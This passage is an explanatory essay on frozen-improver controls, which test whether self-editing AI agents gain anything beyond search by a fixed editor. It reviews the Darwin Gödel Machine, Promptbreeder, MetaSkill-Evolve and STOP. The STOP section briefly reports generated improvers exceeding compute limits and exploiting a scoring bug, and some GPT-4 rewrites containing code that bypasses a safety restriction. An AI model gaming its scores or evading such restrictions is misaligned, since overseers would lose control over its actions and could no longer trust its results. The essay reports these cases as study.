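# Frozen-improver controls: testing whether self-referential improvement adds anything

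## What a frozen-improver control is

Most AI agents consist of a language model and the software around it, called the scaffold. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change while the agent works. The scaffold contains the prompts, the tools the model can use (such as a command line or a file editor), and the code that determines how many attempts to make and which answer to submit. Because a scaffold is only text and language models write code well, an agent can rewrite its own. Several research groups have built agents that do this repeatedly, so that each version edits its own scaffold to produce the next.

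Scores in self-editing systems usually go up. Each version may edit better than the last, but an editor that never improves might also find better agents, given many tries and a rule for keeping the good ones. A frozen-improver control helps separate these explanations. Researchers run the same system again, except that one unchanging program, usually the one they started from, makes every edit. They then subtract the second run's score from the first's to estimate how much self-editing contributed.

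The hope that self-editing is special goes back at least to Good (1965), who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. Schmidhuber (2003) formalized the idea in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a program that contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. It rewrites any part of its own code, including the proof searcher, as soon as it has proved that rewriting now brings more expected utility than leaving the code alone. It must skip any improvement it cannot prove, which in practice means nearly all of them. Current systems instead test each new version on a benchmark.

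Replacing Schmidhuber's proof with a benchmark score creates the need for a control. The proof compares the rewrite with everything the unedited program might still do, including later rewrites. The score shows only that the new version solves more test tasks, not whether it is also better at editing.

### Target agent, improver and outer loop

The target agent is the program whose score on the tasks counts. The improver is the program that edits agents to make new versions. The outer loop around both is the set of rules for choosing which agent to edit next, scoring the result and deciding whether to keep it. Many outer loops keep an archive of earlier agents and pick the next one to edit from it.

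Papers use other names for these roles, and one program can fill two of them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) has a "task agent" and a "meta agent" and puts both into one editable program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) uses a single coding agent for both jobs, which repairs other people's code to earn its score and edits its own code to produce its successor. The paper assumes that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at editing.

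The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) writes an agent's model weights as θ and its scaffold as Σ, and treats training θ and editing Σ as two different routes to self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents edit only Σ.

Agents mostly cannot change the outer loop, even in systems described as self-referential. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it selects parents or maintains its archive. The main hyperagent experiments also keep parent selection fixed, to isolate the effect of self-modification. *VERSE* (2026) describes an improver that may rewrite its own system prompts, instruction files and the code that runs at set points in its loop. Evaluation, selection and the budget for each round stay fixed so that methods remain comparable.

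### Meta Agent Search, a designer that never changes

The later controls follow the model of Meta Agent Search, a method with no self-reference that Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) built in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. One fixed improver, GPT-4 with a fixed set of prompts, designs a long series of target agents. The target agents run on the weaker and cheaper GPT-3.5, and each is a single Python function that takes in a question and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines handles routine tasks such as querying the model, so the improver only has to write that function.

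The archive starts with well-known hand-designed agents, such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step before it answers. The improver reads the archive, describes a new agent in words, writes the code, and then reviews its work twice to check for bugs and make sure the design is new. The outer loop tests the agent on validation questions. If the code fails, the improver gets up to five attempts to fix it. The agent then enters the archive with its score, good or bad, and the next iteration begins. Hu and colleagues ran 25 iterations on ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, and 30 on each of four other benchmarks.

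The fixed improver's best agents scored higher than the best hand-designed ones. On MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in many languages, they answered 53.4% correctly, against 39.0%. On the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, they reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 79.4, against 65.8. The gaps were smaller, with overlapping confidence intervals, on the broad multi-subject test MMLU (69.6% against 65.9%) and on graduate-level science questions (34.6% against 31.6%).

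The designs also built on one another. The best ARC agent collected several kinds of feedback on its draft answers, and Hu and colleagues traced these components to ideas that first appeared at iterations 5, 11 and 12. The improver was the same program throughout what looked like cumulative progress, and only its input changed as the archive grew.

So "frozen" applies to the improver's code and prompts, and the improver can still read more as the run goes on. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, makes a similar distinction. A robot that refits its success detector to new data under a fixed training procedure is just running that procedure. The procedure itself is updated when its objective, update rule or selection criterion changes and the change is kept for later rounds. A system can combine both kinds of change. In *SelfSearch* (2026), each new agent becomes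 the next improver and also reads records of earlier editing sessions, and the ablations (runs with one ingredient removed) suggest that the records and the evolving improver both help.

The improver that Hu and colleagues used is itself an agent, so the same search could in principle improve it too. They listed this as future work under the name "higher-order ADAS" (ADAS is the initials of their paper's title).

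### Two runs that differ in one line

The Darwin Gödel Machine took that step for coding agents, and Zhang and colleagues restored the fixed designer in its control run. Here `g_0` is the seed, the human-written agent from which both runs start, and `p` is the parent, the agent that the outer loop has just picked. `x.modify(y)` means that agent x edits agent y's code.

| Step | Self-referential arm | Frozen-improver control |
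|---|---|---|
| Start | archive holds `g_0` and its score | archive holds `g_0` and its score |
| Choice | outer loop picks a parent `p` | outer loop picks a parent `p` |
| Edit | `child = p.modify(p)` | `child = g_0.modify(p)` |
| Test | child attempts the benchmark | child attempts the benchmark |
| Storage | child joins the archive if it can still edit code | child joins the archive if it can still edit code |

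The target agents in the control still evolve. Each child inherits its parent's changes and receives one more, so a lineage can accumulate a dozen edits, all made by `g_0`. Any editing skill a child picks up along the way may help it on the benchmark, but the child never edits another agent.

Zhang and colleagues present this control as a replication of Meta Agent Search in their setting, but it matches only loosely. Both keep the improver fixed. In Meta Agent Search, the improver looks over the archive and writes a complete new function, without starting from a chosen parent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's control, `g_0` receives one parent's code and alters it.

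Let `s_0` be the seed's score, `S_frozen` the best final score in the control and `S_self` the best final score in the self-referential arm. The total gain then splits in two:

`S_self − s_0 = (S_frozen − s_0) + (S_self − S_frozen)`

The first bracket is what search with an unchanging editor achieves, and the second estimates what edited improvers add to it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, they were 19 and 11 percentage points. The control exists to rule out the hypothesis that search with a fixed editor explains all the gains. A second bracket reliably above zero rules this out, and one close to zero does not. The second bracket can also be negative, because self-editing may damage the editor, which cannot happen in the control. It therefore measures the net effect of good and bad changes to the improver.

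*Who Improves the Robot?* sets a stricter standard for calling a gain recursive. Each updated improvement procedure must produce a better system, measured across tasks, than the procedure just before it does when both start from the same generation and experience and have the same budget. A frozen-improver control compares the later improvers as a group with `g_0`, so a single lucky change to the improver can be enough to produce a difference.

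The estimate also depends on how closely the arms match. They need the same seed, model weights, outer loop and budget. When Hu and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search from an empty archive, its maths score rose from 53.4% to 67.5%, a shift about as large as its advantage over the best hand-designed agent. Two arms with different starting archives could therefore differ by that much without any self-reference. Results also vary by chance, because language models sample their output. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians with confidence intervals.

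A frozen-improver control can only test the parts of the improver that were free to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, `p.modify(p)` covers only part of the work. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, first reads the logs of the parent's failed attempts and proposes one change, which the parent then implements. The agents cannot edit this diagnosis step, so a gap between the arms reflects edited agents that are better at implementing changes. It is little evidence about whether they would be better at choosing them. In the hyperagents, choosing what to change is part of the editable program.

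### The first edit is the same in both runs

At the first iteration, the archive contains only `g_0`, so the outer loop must pick it as `p`, and both expressions in the table reduce to `g_0.modify(g_0)`. The two runs may still produce different children because the model's output is partly random, but they draw from the same distribution.

The same is true of every later iteration in which the outer loop returns to `g_0`. The Darwin Gödel Machine can do this at any point, because any agent without a perfect score can still be selected. The arms first differ when an edited agent acts as improver, so the earliest agent that self-reference can produce is a grandchild of the seed.

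A gain from the first edit cannot be recursive, however large it is. If the seed scores 20%, its first child scores 35% and nothing later beats 35%, the system has improved itself, but `g_0` wrote the winning edit and the control had the same chance of finding it. A steep early rise in the score is therefore poor evidence of recursion. The relevant part of the curve comes after edited agents take over the editing.

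Self-reference may contribute nothing even to a grandchild agent. Suppose the first edit adds a rule for formatting answers to exam questions and changes nothing the agent uses to edit code. The edited agent then edits code just as `g_0` would, so the self-referential and frozen-improver runs remain equivalent for another generation.

### Comparisons that are easy to mistake for it

Papers on self-improving agents tend to lead with the improvement over the original seed agent. This figure is the sum of both brackets in the equation above, and it depends heavily on how good the seed was. Zhang and colleagues kept their seed simple so that improvement would be easy to see. Its file editor, for example, could only show or overwrite whole files. That is sensible for a demonstration, but it means any competent improver, frozen or not, can find plenty of easy gains.

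The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents also have a run without an archive, which is easy to confuse with the frozen-improver control because the same charts show both. In this run each agent still edits itself, `child = p.modify(p)`, but the newest version replaces its predecessor, so the search cannot branch off from an older agent when an edit turns out badly. This keeps self-reference and removes part of the outer loop, which is the reverse of freezing the improver. A poor result is therefore evidence for keeping old versions, but it doesn't show how much self-editing adds.

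Human-built agents are another common baseline. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper compares its results on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, with those of Aider, a coding assistant whose developer had tested it against the same benchmark for over a year. Beating Aider shows that the search produced something useful. It doesn't show whether self-modification helped, since Meta Agent Search, whose improver never changed, had already beaten every hand-designed agent in its comparison on reading and maths.

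## Promptbreeder and MetaSkill-Evolve: fixing the instructions that write new prompts and skills

A single written instruction can serve as an improver. For example, a language model given a prompt and the instruction "make this more detailed" returns a new prompt. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) builds an evolutionary search around such instructions and lets the search rewrite them too. Freezing the improver in such a system only requires keeping the original instructions, as one of the paper's ablations does.

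The Promptbreeder experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model that newer models surpassed long ago. MetaSkill-Evolve, a 2026 system, has a similar two-level structure with much longer instructions, and its developers also tested a version in which the upper level stays fixed.

### One generation of Promptbreeder

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units. Each unit typically holds two task-prompts, which the model receives one after the other when it answers a question, and one mutation-prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite a task-prompt. The model with its task-prompts is the target agent, and the same model with a mutation-prompt is the improver. Reduced to one task-prompt, a unit might contain these texts:

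- Task-prompt `P`: "Draw a diagram representing the math problem"
- Mutation-prompt `M`: "Mutate the prompt with an unexpected twist"

All units also share a fixed hypermutation prompt `H`, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Each generation then goes as follows.

1. The outer loop sorts the units into random pairs.
2. Each unit answers 100 randomly drawn training questions, and its score is the share it gets right.
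3. In each pair, a copy of the winner overwrites the loser.
4. The outer loop picks one of nine operators at random and uses it to alter the copy.

The standard operator computes `P' = LLM(M + P)`, where `+` joins two texts. From the unit above, the model might produce "Retell the problem as a comic strip, then solve it" (an invented example). A hypermutation first rewrites the mutation-prompt, `M' = LLM(H + M)`, and then immediately uses the result to rewrite the task-prompt, `P' = LLM(M' + P)`. The copy keeps `M'`. Selection never scores a mutation-prompt directly, so `M'` spreads only if the task-prompts paired with it keep winning.

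Hypermutation has a second form, which ignores `M`. The model writes a replacement mutation-prompt from the problem description and a randomly drawn "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step". Only the first form passes anything from one mutation-prompt to the next, and even there the fixed text `H` directs the rewriting, so a mutation-prompt never edits another mutation-prompt.

Several other operators don't use the mutation-prompt. One prompts the model for "A list of 100 hints" about the problem and takes the first. Another, called Lamarckian, shows the model a correct worked answer and has it infer the instruction that led to that answer. Freezing the mutation-prompts therefore leaves much of the search unchanged.

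### How much of the score came from trying many prompts

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Promptbreeder's best prompt scored 83.9%. OPRO, which rewrites prompts with one fixed instruction, had reached 80.2% with the same model. This resembles a frozen-improver comparison, but OPRO also uses different operators and tests its prompts on a small fixed set of training questions, so any of these differences could explain the 3.7-point gap. Promptbreeder's best prompt was the single word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. Since such arbitrary wording can score highest, a search may do well simply by trying many prompts.

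The conference version of *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024) added a baseline of 2,000 prompts generated with the method that creates the initial population, with no evolution afterwards. This reached only 65.5% on GSM8K, so evolution mattered a great deal there. On the other seven benchmarks, the full system led the baseline by at most 4.3 points, and by less than two on three of them. Hypermutation is one part of the evolutionary search that the baseline leaves out, so outside GSM8K there was little gain for hypermutation to explain.

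### Switching off hypermutation

Fernando and colleagues tested four self-referential components on the maths datasets and on ETHOS, a hate-speech classification dataset. They removed one component at a time and put something simpler in its place:

- The plain problem description replaced the varied initial task-prompts.
- A single instruction, the same text as `H`, replaced the varied initial mutation-prompts.
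- Ordinary mutations of the task-prompt replaced the Lamarckian operator.
- Ordinary mutations of the task-prompt replaced hypermutation.

Only the last of these is a frozen-improver control. It is fairly careful, because it replaces each hypermutation with an ordinary mutation. Both kinds of mutation produce a new task-prompt, so both arms create the same number of candidates. The full system makes one extra model call to rewrite the mutation-prompt, but this adds little compute compared with scoring each unit on 100 questions.

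The results are harder to use because Fernando and colleagues scored each ablation by how often it was ahead of the full system at the same point in the run. Zero means that removing the component made no difference, and −100% means that the ablated run was almost always behind. A deficit of half a point counts the same as one of ten points, so we can't tell from these scores how much accuracy was lost on the maths datasets when hypermutation was removed. Removing any of the components usually did harm, and the varied initial task-prompts mattered most on every dataset. The exception they single out is GSM8K, where varied initial mutation-prompts made the search worse than starting every unit with the same plain instruction.

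These runs were also small, with 10 units and 200 evaluations, and Fernando and colleagues mention no repeats. If each generation scores the ten units in five pairs, a run contains about 100 replacements. Two of the nine operators are hypermutations, so roughly 22 replacements change a mutation-prompt. About half of those discard the old mutation-prompt, which leaves around 11 rewrites across the whole population that build on an earlier one. Even a clear loss from freezing would be weak evidence about whether improvements to the improver accumulate.

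For ETHOS, the Promptbreeder paper reports accuracies on a harder version of the task, in which the problem description was only "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%. Removing the Lamarckian operator caused the largest drop, to 64.6%. Removing hypermutation and both kinds of varied initial prompt together gave 68.7%. Fernando and colleagues then restored "online mutation", their term elsewhere for changing mutation-prompts during a run, and the score rose to 70.4%. Restoring varied initial mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%, and the varied initial task-prompts account for the remaining 7.9 points.

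On that reading, hypermutation added 1.7 points, less than any other component. The figure depends on the order in which the components were restored, and it's unclear whether ordinary mutations filled the empty slots in this experiment.

Hypermutation may also help by keeping the mutation-prompts varied, even if it doesn't make them better. Without it, no new mutation-prompt can enter the population, and an existing one may disappear each time a winner overwrites a loser. A population of ten could soon have only two or three distinct mutation-prompts. Drawing new ones at random would restore the variety without improving on any earlier one, but the ablation removes both forms of hypermutation at once, so it can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of improvement.

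Fernando and colleagues measured the improvers more directly in a GSM8K run, ranking the evolved mutation-prompts by how often applying each one produced a better task-prompt. Comparing early and late mutation-prompts on that measure, starting from the same task-prompts, would have come closer to testing for recursive gains than the ablation did.

### The two loops of MetaSkill-Evolve

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) evolves skills, which are Markdown files that tell an agent how to handle a type of task. The target agent is a language model with a task skill loaded. The improver consists of five agents that run on the same model, Gemma-4 31B, each with its own instruction file. Together, the five files make up the meta-skill. Each branch of the search has its own task skill and meta-skill.

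The fast loop edits the task skill. It runs the current skill on a batch of training questions and picks the worst failure, such as a misread table. The first agent diagnoses the failure and assigns it a short tag. The second looks up earlier edits that addressed similar failures, in the same branch and in others. The third decides how many new versions to make, up to three. The fourth proposes an edit for each version, and the fifth writes the edits into the skill files. The loop then scores each new version on validation questions, and a version can become a parent only if it beats the one it came from.

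The slow loop edits the meta-skill after every second round of the fast loop. It averages the gains from the recent edits and combines this average with the diagnoses and outcomes in a record that looks like a single failed training example. The same five agents read this record and rewrite all five of their own instruction files. So the meta-skill directs its own revision, whereas Promptbreeder uses the fixed text `H` for this step. The number, roles and order of the agents don't change.

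The slow loop also affects which branch the search extends next. Each candidate gets the score `U + 0.5P + 0.25N`, where `U` is the skill's validation accuracy, `P` is the average gain of the versions made from it so far, and `N` shrinks each time the search picks that candidate. `P` is meant to measure how good the meta-skill is, so it gives the improver some direct weight in selection. It's a rough measure because a weak task skill is easier to improve than a strong one under the same meta-skill.

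*You Live More Than Once* (2026) describes HiSME, a similar two-level system, and includes case studies of what a revised meta-skill contains. One set of learned rules instructs the system to keep requirements that follow from a tool's documented interface and to distrust rules triggered by surface words such as "urgent". These rules could improve many later skill edits in the same domain, but it's less obvious that they would help in writing a better meta-skill, which a compounding gain requires.

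By default, MetaSkill-Evolve runs for five rounds, and its slow loop makes revisions after rounds two and four. The first revision can guide rounds three to five and the second can guide only round five, which leaves very few rounds for testing whether improvements compound.

### The arm with a fixed meta-skill

Wang and colleagues ran an arm, called Single-Level Evolution, in which the meta-skill never changes. They tested it on OfficeQA (questions about business documents), SealQA (questions that call for web search) and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). The figures are percent accuracy on held-out test items.

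| Arm | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78 | 29.17 | 92.31 |
| Hand-written skill, never edited | 36.09 | 29.41 | 90.38 |
| Skill edited, meta-skill fixed | 48.94 | 37.21 | 92.31 |
| Both edited | 55.32 | 45.26 | 94.23 |
| Both edited, no retrieval from other branches | 39.84 | 41.44 | 92.31 |
| Both edited, six rounds instead of five | 48.94 | 44.14 | 90.38 |

The full system beats the fixed meta-skill by 6.38 points on OfficeQA, 8.05 on SealQA and 1.92 on ALFWorld. Taken at face value, the fixed improver produced about two-thirds of the gain over the hand-written skill on OfficeQA and about half on SealQA. The ALFWorld difference is one extra success in 52 episodes.

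Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to the slow loop and write that updating the meta-skill is the only difference between the two arms, but their description of the set-up contradicts this. The fixed arm also can't retrieve edits from other branches, and it makes only one new version per round, while the full system can make three. In the full system, the initial meta-skill could retrieve those edits and make three versions, so the control is a weakened copy of the initial improver. The paper also lists an ablation that switches off only the meta-skill updates, and its scores are identical to the fixed arm's on all three benchmarks. The two rows probably report the same run, so it's unclear which settings that run had.

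The fifth row of the table allows a slightly fairer comparison with the fixed arm, because neither arm can retrieve edits from other branches. In this comparison, updating the meta-skill lowers the score by 9.1 points on OfficeQA, raises it by 4.2 on SealQA and doesn't change it on ALFWorld. The updating arm could still make more versions per round, so a smaller budget is unlikely to explain its lower score on OfficeQA.

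Chance could account for much of this. Wang and colleagues report one accuracy per arm, without error bars. When they ran the full system for one more round, with one more update to the meta-skill, its OfficeQA score fell to exactly the fixed arm's, and its ALFWorld score fell below the fixed arm's. They fairly warn that the two set-ups needn't agree, but a single run per arm can't establish an OfficeQA advantage that one extra round can eliminate. The SealQA advantage held up better, at 6.9 points.

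The arms of the SealQA ablation may not share a test set, although Wang and colleagues say they scored everything on the same held-out questions. Most of the scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 111 (41.44% is 46 of 111), but 45.26% and 37.21% do not.

MetaSkill-Evolve also varied how often the slow loop acts, keeping the number of updates at three. With two, four and eight rounds between updates, OfficeQA accuracy was 48.94%, 41.35% and 39.84%. The paper attributes the drop to late rewrites of the meta-skill that no longer match the task skill and undo useful edits. If so, updates can do harm. On OfficeQA, the arm with no updates beat the two slower schedules despite having far fewer rounds.

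### When nothing replaces the removed edits

| | Promptbreeder without hypermutation | MetaSkill-Evolve with a fixed meta-skill |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | each unit's mutation-prompt | all five instruction files |
| In place of the removed edits | an ordinary mutation each time | nothing |
| Other differences from the full system | one model call fewer per replaced hypermutation | fewer versions per round, no retrieval from other branches |
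| Size of the run | 10 units, 200 evaluations | 5 rounds |

Suppose an improver has a fixed 30% chance of producing a better skill on each attempt. With one attempt per round, 30% of rounds bring progress. With three independent attempts, 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, do. An arm with three attempts per round will therefore improve more often than an arm with one, even though both use the same improver, and the gap will look like a benefit of self-reference. This objection applies to the MetaSkill-Evolve comparison but mostly not to the Promptbreeder one.

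A better control for MetaSkill-Evolve would keep the initial meta-skill fixed, let it produce up to three versions per round and retrieve from every branch, and use the compute saved by skipping the two updates for extra edits to the task skill. It would also need several runs per arm.

The result of such a control would still depend on how good the initial meta-skill is. Wang and colleagues start from brief documents that describe each agent's role. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), models revised their own task skills over five rounds, with or without a fixed meta-skill in their prompt. Every model ended with a higher score when it had the meta-skill. Self-revision without it helped little and was unstable. If good instructions for revising skills help this much without being edited, a more carefully written starting meta-skill might close part of the gap that Wang and colleagues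 attribute to recursion.

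## The Self-Taught Optimizer: an improver compared with its own seed

In Promptbreeder and MetaSkill-Evolve, an improver survives mainly because the prompts or skills attached to it score well. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) scored improvers directly, by giving each one the same weak program to improve and measuring how well the result performed. STOP is one of the clearest early measurements of whether an evolved improver beats the human-written one. It lacks the simple control needed to measure how much of the advantage came from letting improvers edit themselves.

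The results are dated, since most of the experiments used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Zelikman and colleagues also doubted that STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts build by hand. The design is still useful because it is small enough for readers to see every part of the comparison.

### The seed, the utility and the meta-utility

An improver in STOP is a Python program `I(u, s, L)`. It takes a utility `u`, a starting program `s` and a language model `L`, and returns a new program that should score higher under `u`. The utility consists of a function that the improver can call to score any program and a text description of that function, usually its source code, which the improver can pass to the model.

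The seed improver, `I_0`, is about twenty lines long in Zelikman and colleagues' first version of the paper. Shortened, it does this:

```
def improve(s, u, L):
    prompt = "Improve this program:" + s + description of u
    candidates = one batch of answers from L to the prompt
    return the candidate with the highest u
```

The full prompt tells the model it is an expert programmer and asks for a "novel and non-trivial" improvement. The seed's last line compares only the new candidates, so it returns one of them even if all are worse than `s`.

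To compare improvers, STOP needs a score for the improver itself. This is the meta-utility, the average score of the programs that an improver produces across a set `D` of downstream tasks:

`û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))`, summed over the tasks `(u, s)` in `D`

If an improver works on five tasks and its programs score 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, its meta-utility is 60%.

An improver accepts any program and any utility, so it also accepts its own source code and the meta-utility. That gives the recursion:

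`I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)`

The previous improver appears twice on the right, first as the program doing the editing and then as the text it edits. In the first round, the seed prompts GPT-4 to improve the seed's own code. Each answer is a complete new improver. The meta-utility scores each one by running it on the downstream tasks, which takes many more GPT-4 calls. The seed returns the improver with the highest average score, and that improver then edits itself in round two. A round used about 3,000 GPT-4 calls.

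The unusually simple outer loop repeats this step a set number of times and enforces limits on model calls and scoring. STOP keeps no archive, so it can't return to an earlier improver after a bad edit. The improver itself selects among candidates, so self-editing can change the selection rule as well as how candidates are written.

GPT-4 doesn't see the downstream task while it rewrites an improver. `û` is described only as an average score over some tasks, and the prompt inside the improver has placeholders for the task and program. GPT-4 therefore can't write tricks for a particular task into the improver, although selection still favours improvers that happen to suit the downstream task.

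### Five runs on noisy parity

The main experiment used a single downstream task, learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks some positions in a string of 10 bits, and the string's label indicates whether those positions contain an odd number of ones. The program receives 100 labelled strings, some with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 more. Guessing gets about half right. The problem is hard for long strings, but with 10 bits there are only 1,024 possible rules, so a program could try them all and keep the one that fits best.

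Zelikman and colleagues filled `D` with five identical copies of this task, because the same improver can produce a good program on one attempt and a bad one on the next. The starting program used simple random sampling. They ran STOP five times and tested the improver from each round on 50 new instances of the problem.

The seed scored 61% with GPT-4. The mean across the five runs then rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement, though individual runs could score lower from one round to the next. The paper plots the later scores as a curve with standard errors but doesn't give their values.

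Two other improvers, neither of which edits itself, provide a comparison. One used chain-of-thought prompting and scored 57.7%, below the seed. The other, a greedy iterative improver, repeatedly asks for an improvement to the best program so far until its budget runs out. It scored 64.2%, about three points above the seed, though it is a standard loop that a person could write in a few minutes. The seed makes a single batch of attempts and never builds on the best one, so the first self-edit could make some easy gains.

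When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce budget limits, most of the generated improvers at first stayed within them, but those that exceeded them scored better and so were selected. A bug in an early version of the parity utility also let a program get an "accuracy" of over 1,000% by returning its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. A rising meta-utility is evidence of a better improver only if the increase doesn't come from exploiting flaws in the scoring function or exceeding the limits.

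### The same loop with weaker models

The seed started at 65% with GPT-3.5, higher than with GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's tendency to write elaborate programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. Self-improvement then made the GPT-3.5 improvers worse on average. Only three of 25 runs (12%) gained at least 3%.

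Self-referential improvement can get stuck when most proposed edits do damage, because an improver that returns its input unchanged can then have the best score in the batch. If it does, it becomes the next editor and returns itself unchanged in every later round. A frozen seed could still write something better in those rounds, so with a weak model the self-referential loop could well do worse than its control.

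The decline alone doesn't establish that, because the seed has no way to reject a whole batch of bad candidates. A loop in which GPT-3.5's seed made every edit might have declined as well. Results with Mixtral, an open-weight model, also got worse over the rounds, but more slowly than with GPT-3.5. Many of Mixtral's edits were small and mostly harmless, such as rewording the prompt or adding documentation.

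### One evolved improver on five new tasks

Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver that had edited itself for four rounds in the parity experiment and tested it on five other tasks without evolving it further. This was an early example of the transfer tests that later became central to the *Hyperagents* experiments. For each task, the seed and the evolved improver received the same starting program.

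| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (weight of the cut) | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

String grid distance comes from a programming competition. Quadratic assignment places facilities to keep costs down, in this version with added preferences about locations. A 3SAT program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. A maxcut program splits a network into two groups so that the links between them have as much total weight as possible.

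The evolved improver outperformed the seed improver on all five tasks, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on quadratic assignment to 53.9 on 3SAT. The starting program for quadratic assignment was already a simulated-annealing search that GPT-4 had written, and the seed improver raised its score by only 0.2 points.

The improver in the table was chosen because it was one of the better performers on parity. That is reasonable for testing whether a good evolved improver is useful elsewhere, but it makes the results weaker evidence of what a typical STOP run produces. The table also has no error bars or results for improvers from the other runs.

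The paper prints this improver's code, which is simpler than one might expect after four rounds. It uses nearly the same prompt as the seed, but sends it in three batches, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. (Temperature controls how varied the model's answers are.) It stores scores to avoid testing the same program twice, and returns the best program from all the batches. A line meant to adjust the temperatures according to the results has no effect, because Python has already fixed the list of temperatures that the loop will use.

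So the evolved improver can choose from up to three times as many candidates as the seed, an advantage similar to the one MetaSkill-Evolve's full system had over its fixed arm. If each 3SAT program either works fully or fails fully, and one batch contains a working program 21.2% of the time, then three independent batches would contain one about 51% of the time (1 − 0.788³). On these crude assumptions, extra attempts alone would produce a little over half of the gain on 3SAT, and the wider range of temperatures might produce some of the rest.

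Using more of the available budget is still a real improvement to the improver. GPT-4 found it without being told to, and it helped on tasks that were not used in the search. But this kind of gain runs out, because an improver under a fixed limit can go from one batch to three, and perhaps to five, but can't keep tripling its attempts.

Zelikman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the meta-utility on a sample of `n` tasks can differ from an improver's true average over all tasks of that kind. With probability at least `1 − δ`, the difference is below

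`ε = √((l × ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)`

for every improver of at most `l` characters from an alphabet of `|Σ|` symbols. The bound is far too loose to help here. For programs of up to 2,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 symbols, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, it requires about 920,000 tasks. The parity experiment had five copies of one task, so the case for generalization rests on the five rows of the table.

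### The missing control

Everything so far compares `I_t` with `I_0` as improvers of downstream programs. A frozen-improver control would need `I_0` to do a different job, which is to edit each new improver:

`I_t = I_0(û, I_{t−1}, L)`

Only the editor has changed. The text being edited is still the latest improver.

| Round | STOP | Frozen-improver control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `I_0(û, I_0, L)` | `I_0(û, I_0, L)` |
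| 2 | `I_1(û, I_1, L)` | `I_0(û, I_1, L)` |
| 3 | `I_2(û, I_2, L)` | `I_0(û, I_2, L)` |

Round one is identical in both arms, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's two runs, so any part of the rise on parity that came from the first edit is due to the seed. The `I_2` in the third row would usually be a different program in each column.

The parity curve and the transfer table compare evolved improvers only with the seed, so they show the total gain but not how much of it came from self-editing. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an arm in which the seed makes every edit. Zelikman and colleagues say they examine the benefits of self-improvement over a "static seed improver", but this baseline is the score at round zero, where the seed improves a parity program but does not repeatedly edit an improver.

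The greedy iterative improver is a hand-written alternative to the evolved improver, and it improves parity programs rather than other improvers, so it isn't a frozen-improver control either. But if the evolved improvers beat it by a wide margin, they must have learned more than simple repetition.

Another experiment came closer by accident. To measure how often a model would try to disable a safety restriction on running code, Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 10,000 independent rewrites of a slightly modified seed. About 0.4% contained code that would bypass the restriction. All the rewrites are first edits, the step both arms share, but nobody ran them, so they have no meta-utility scores. Scoring even a few hundred would have shown how good an improver the seed's first edit can produce, given enough tries.

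The edits made over the rounds don't settle whether self-referential improvement adds anything. According to Zelikman and colleagues, the edits tended to become smaller and less creative, often adding caching or a temperature schedule to an existing idea. There were exceptions, such as a ten-round run in which the first edit made the temperature depend on the number of calls and the second added a rule for stopping early. The seventh edit introduced random switching between exploring new programs and refining known good ones, and the eighth made that choice depend on which had been working better.

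The eighth edit clearly builds on the seventh. But the frozen seed would also have had the seventh improver's code in its prompt, and GPT-4 might have suggested the same extension. An evolved editor could have helped by generating more candidates or choosing among them better, but only results from the second arm can show whether it did.

The simplest version of this test would start from the programs that STOP had already produced. It would have `I_0` and `I_1` each edit the `I_1` from a finished first round many times, and compare the meta-utilities of the results. Both editors would then work on the same text, as *Who Improves the Robot?* requires for a recursive gain. Repeating this with `I_1` and `I_2` as editors of `I_2` would test whether the second change to the improver helped as well.

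Since `I_1` may request more batches than `I_0`, an extra arm could repeat `I_0`'s single batch until it had used as many calls as `I_1`. Comparing the two would then show whether `I_1` has a better method of editing or only makes more attempts.

The cost of a control was probably a consideration in 2023, but not an overwhelming one. Each round took about 3,000 calls, and both arms could have shared the first round, so adding a control to five runs of four rounds would have taken around 45,000 more calls.

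### Why a better improver may be worse at improving itself

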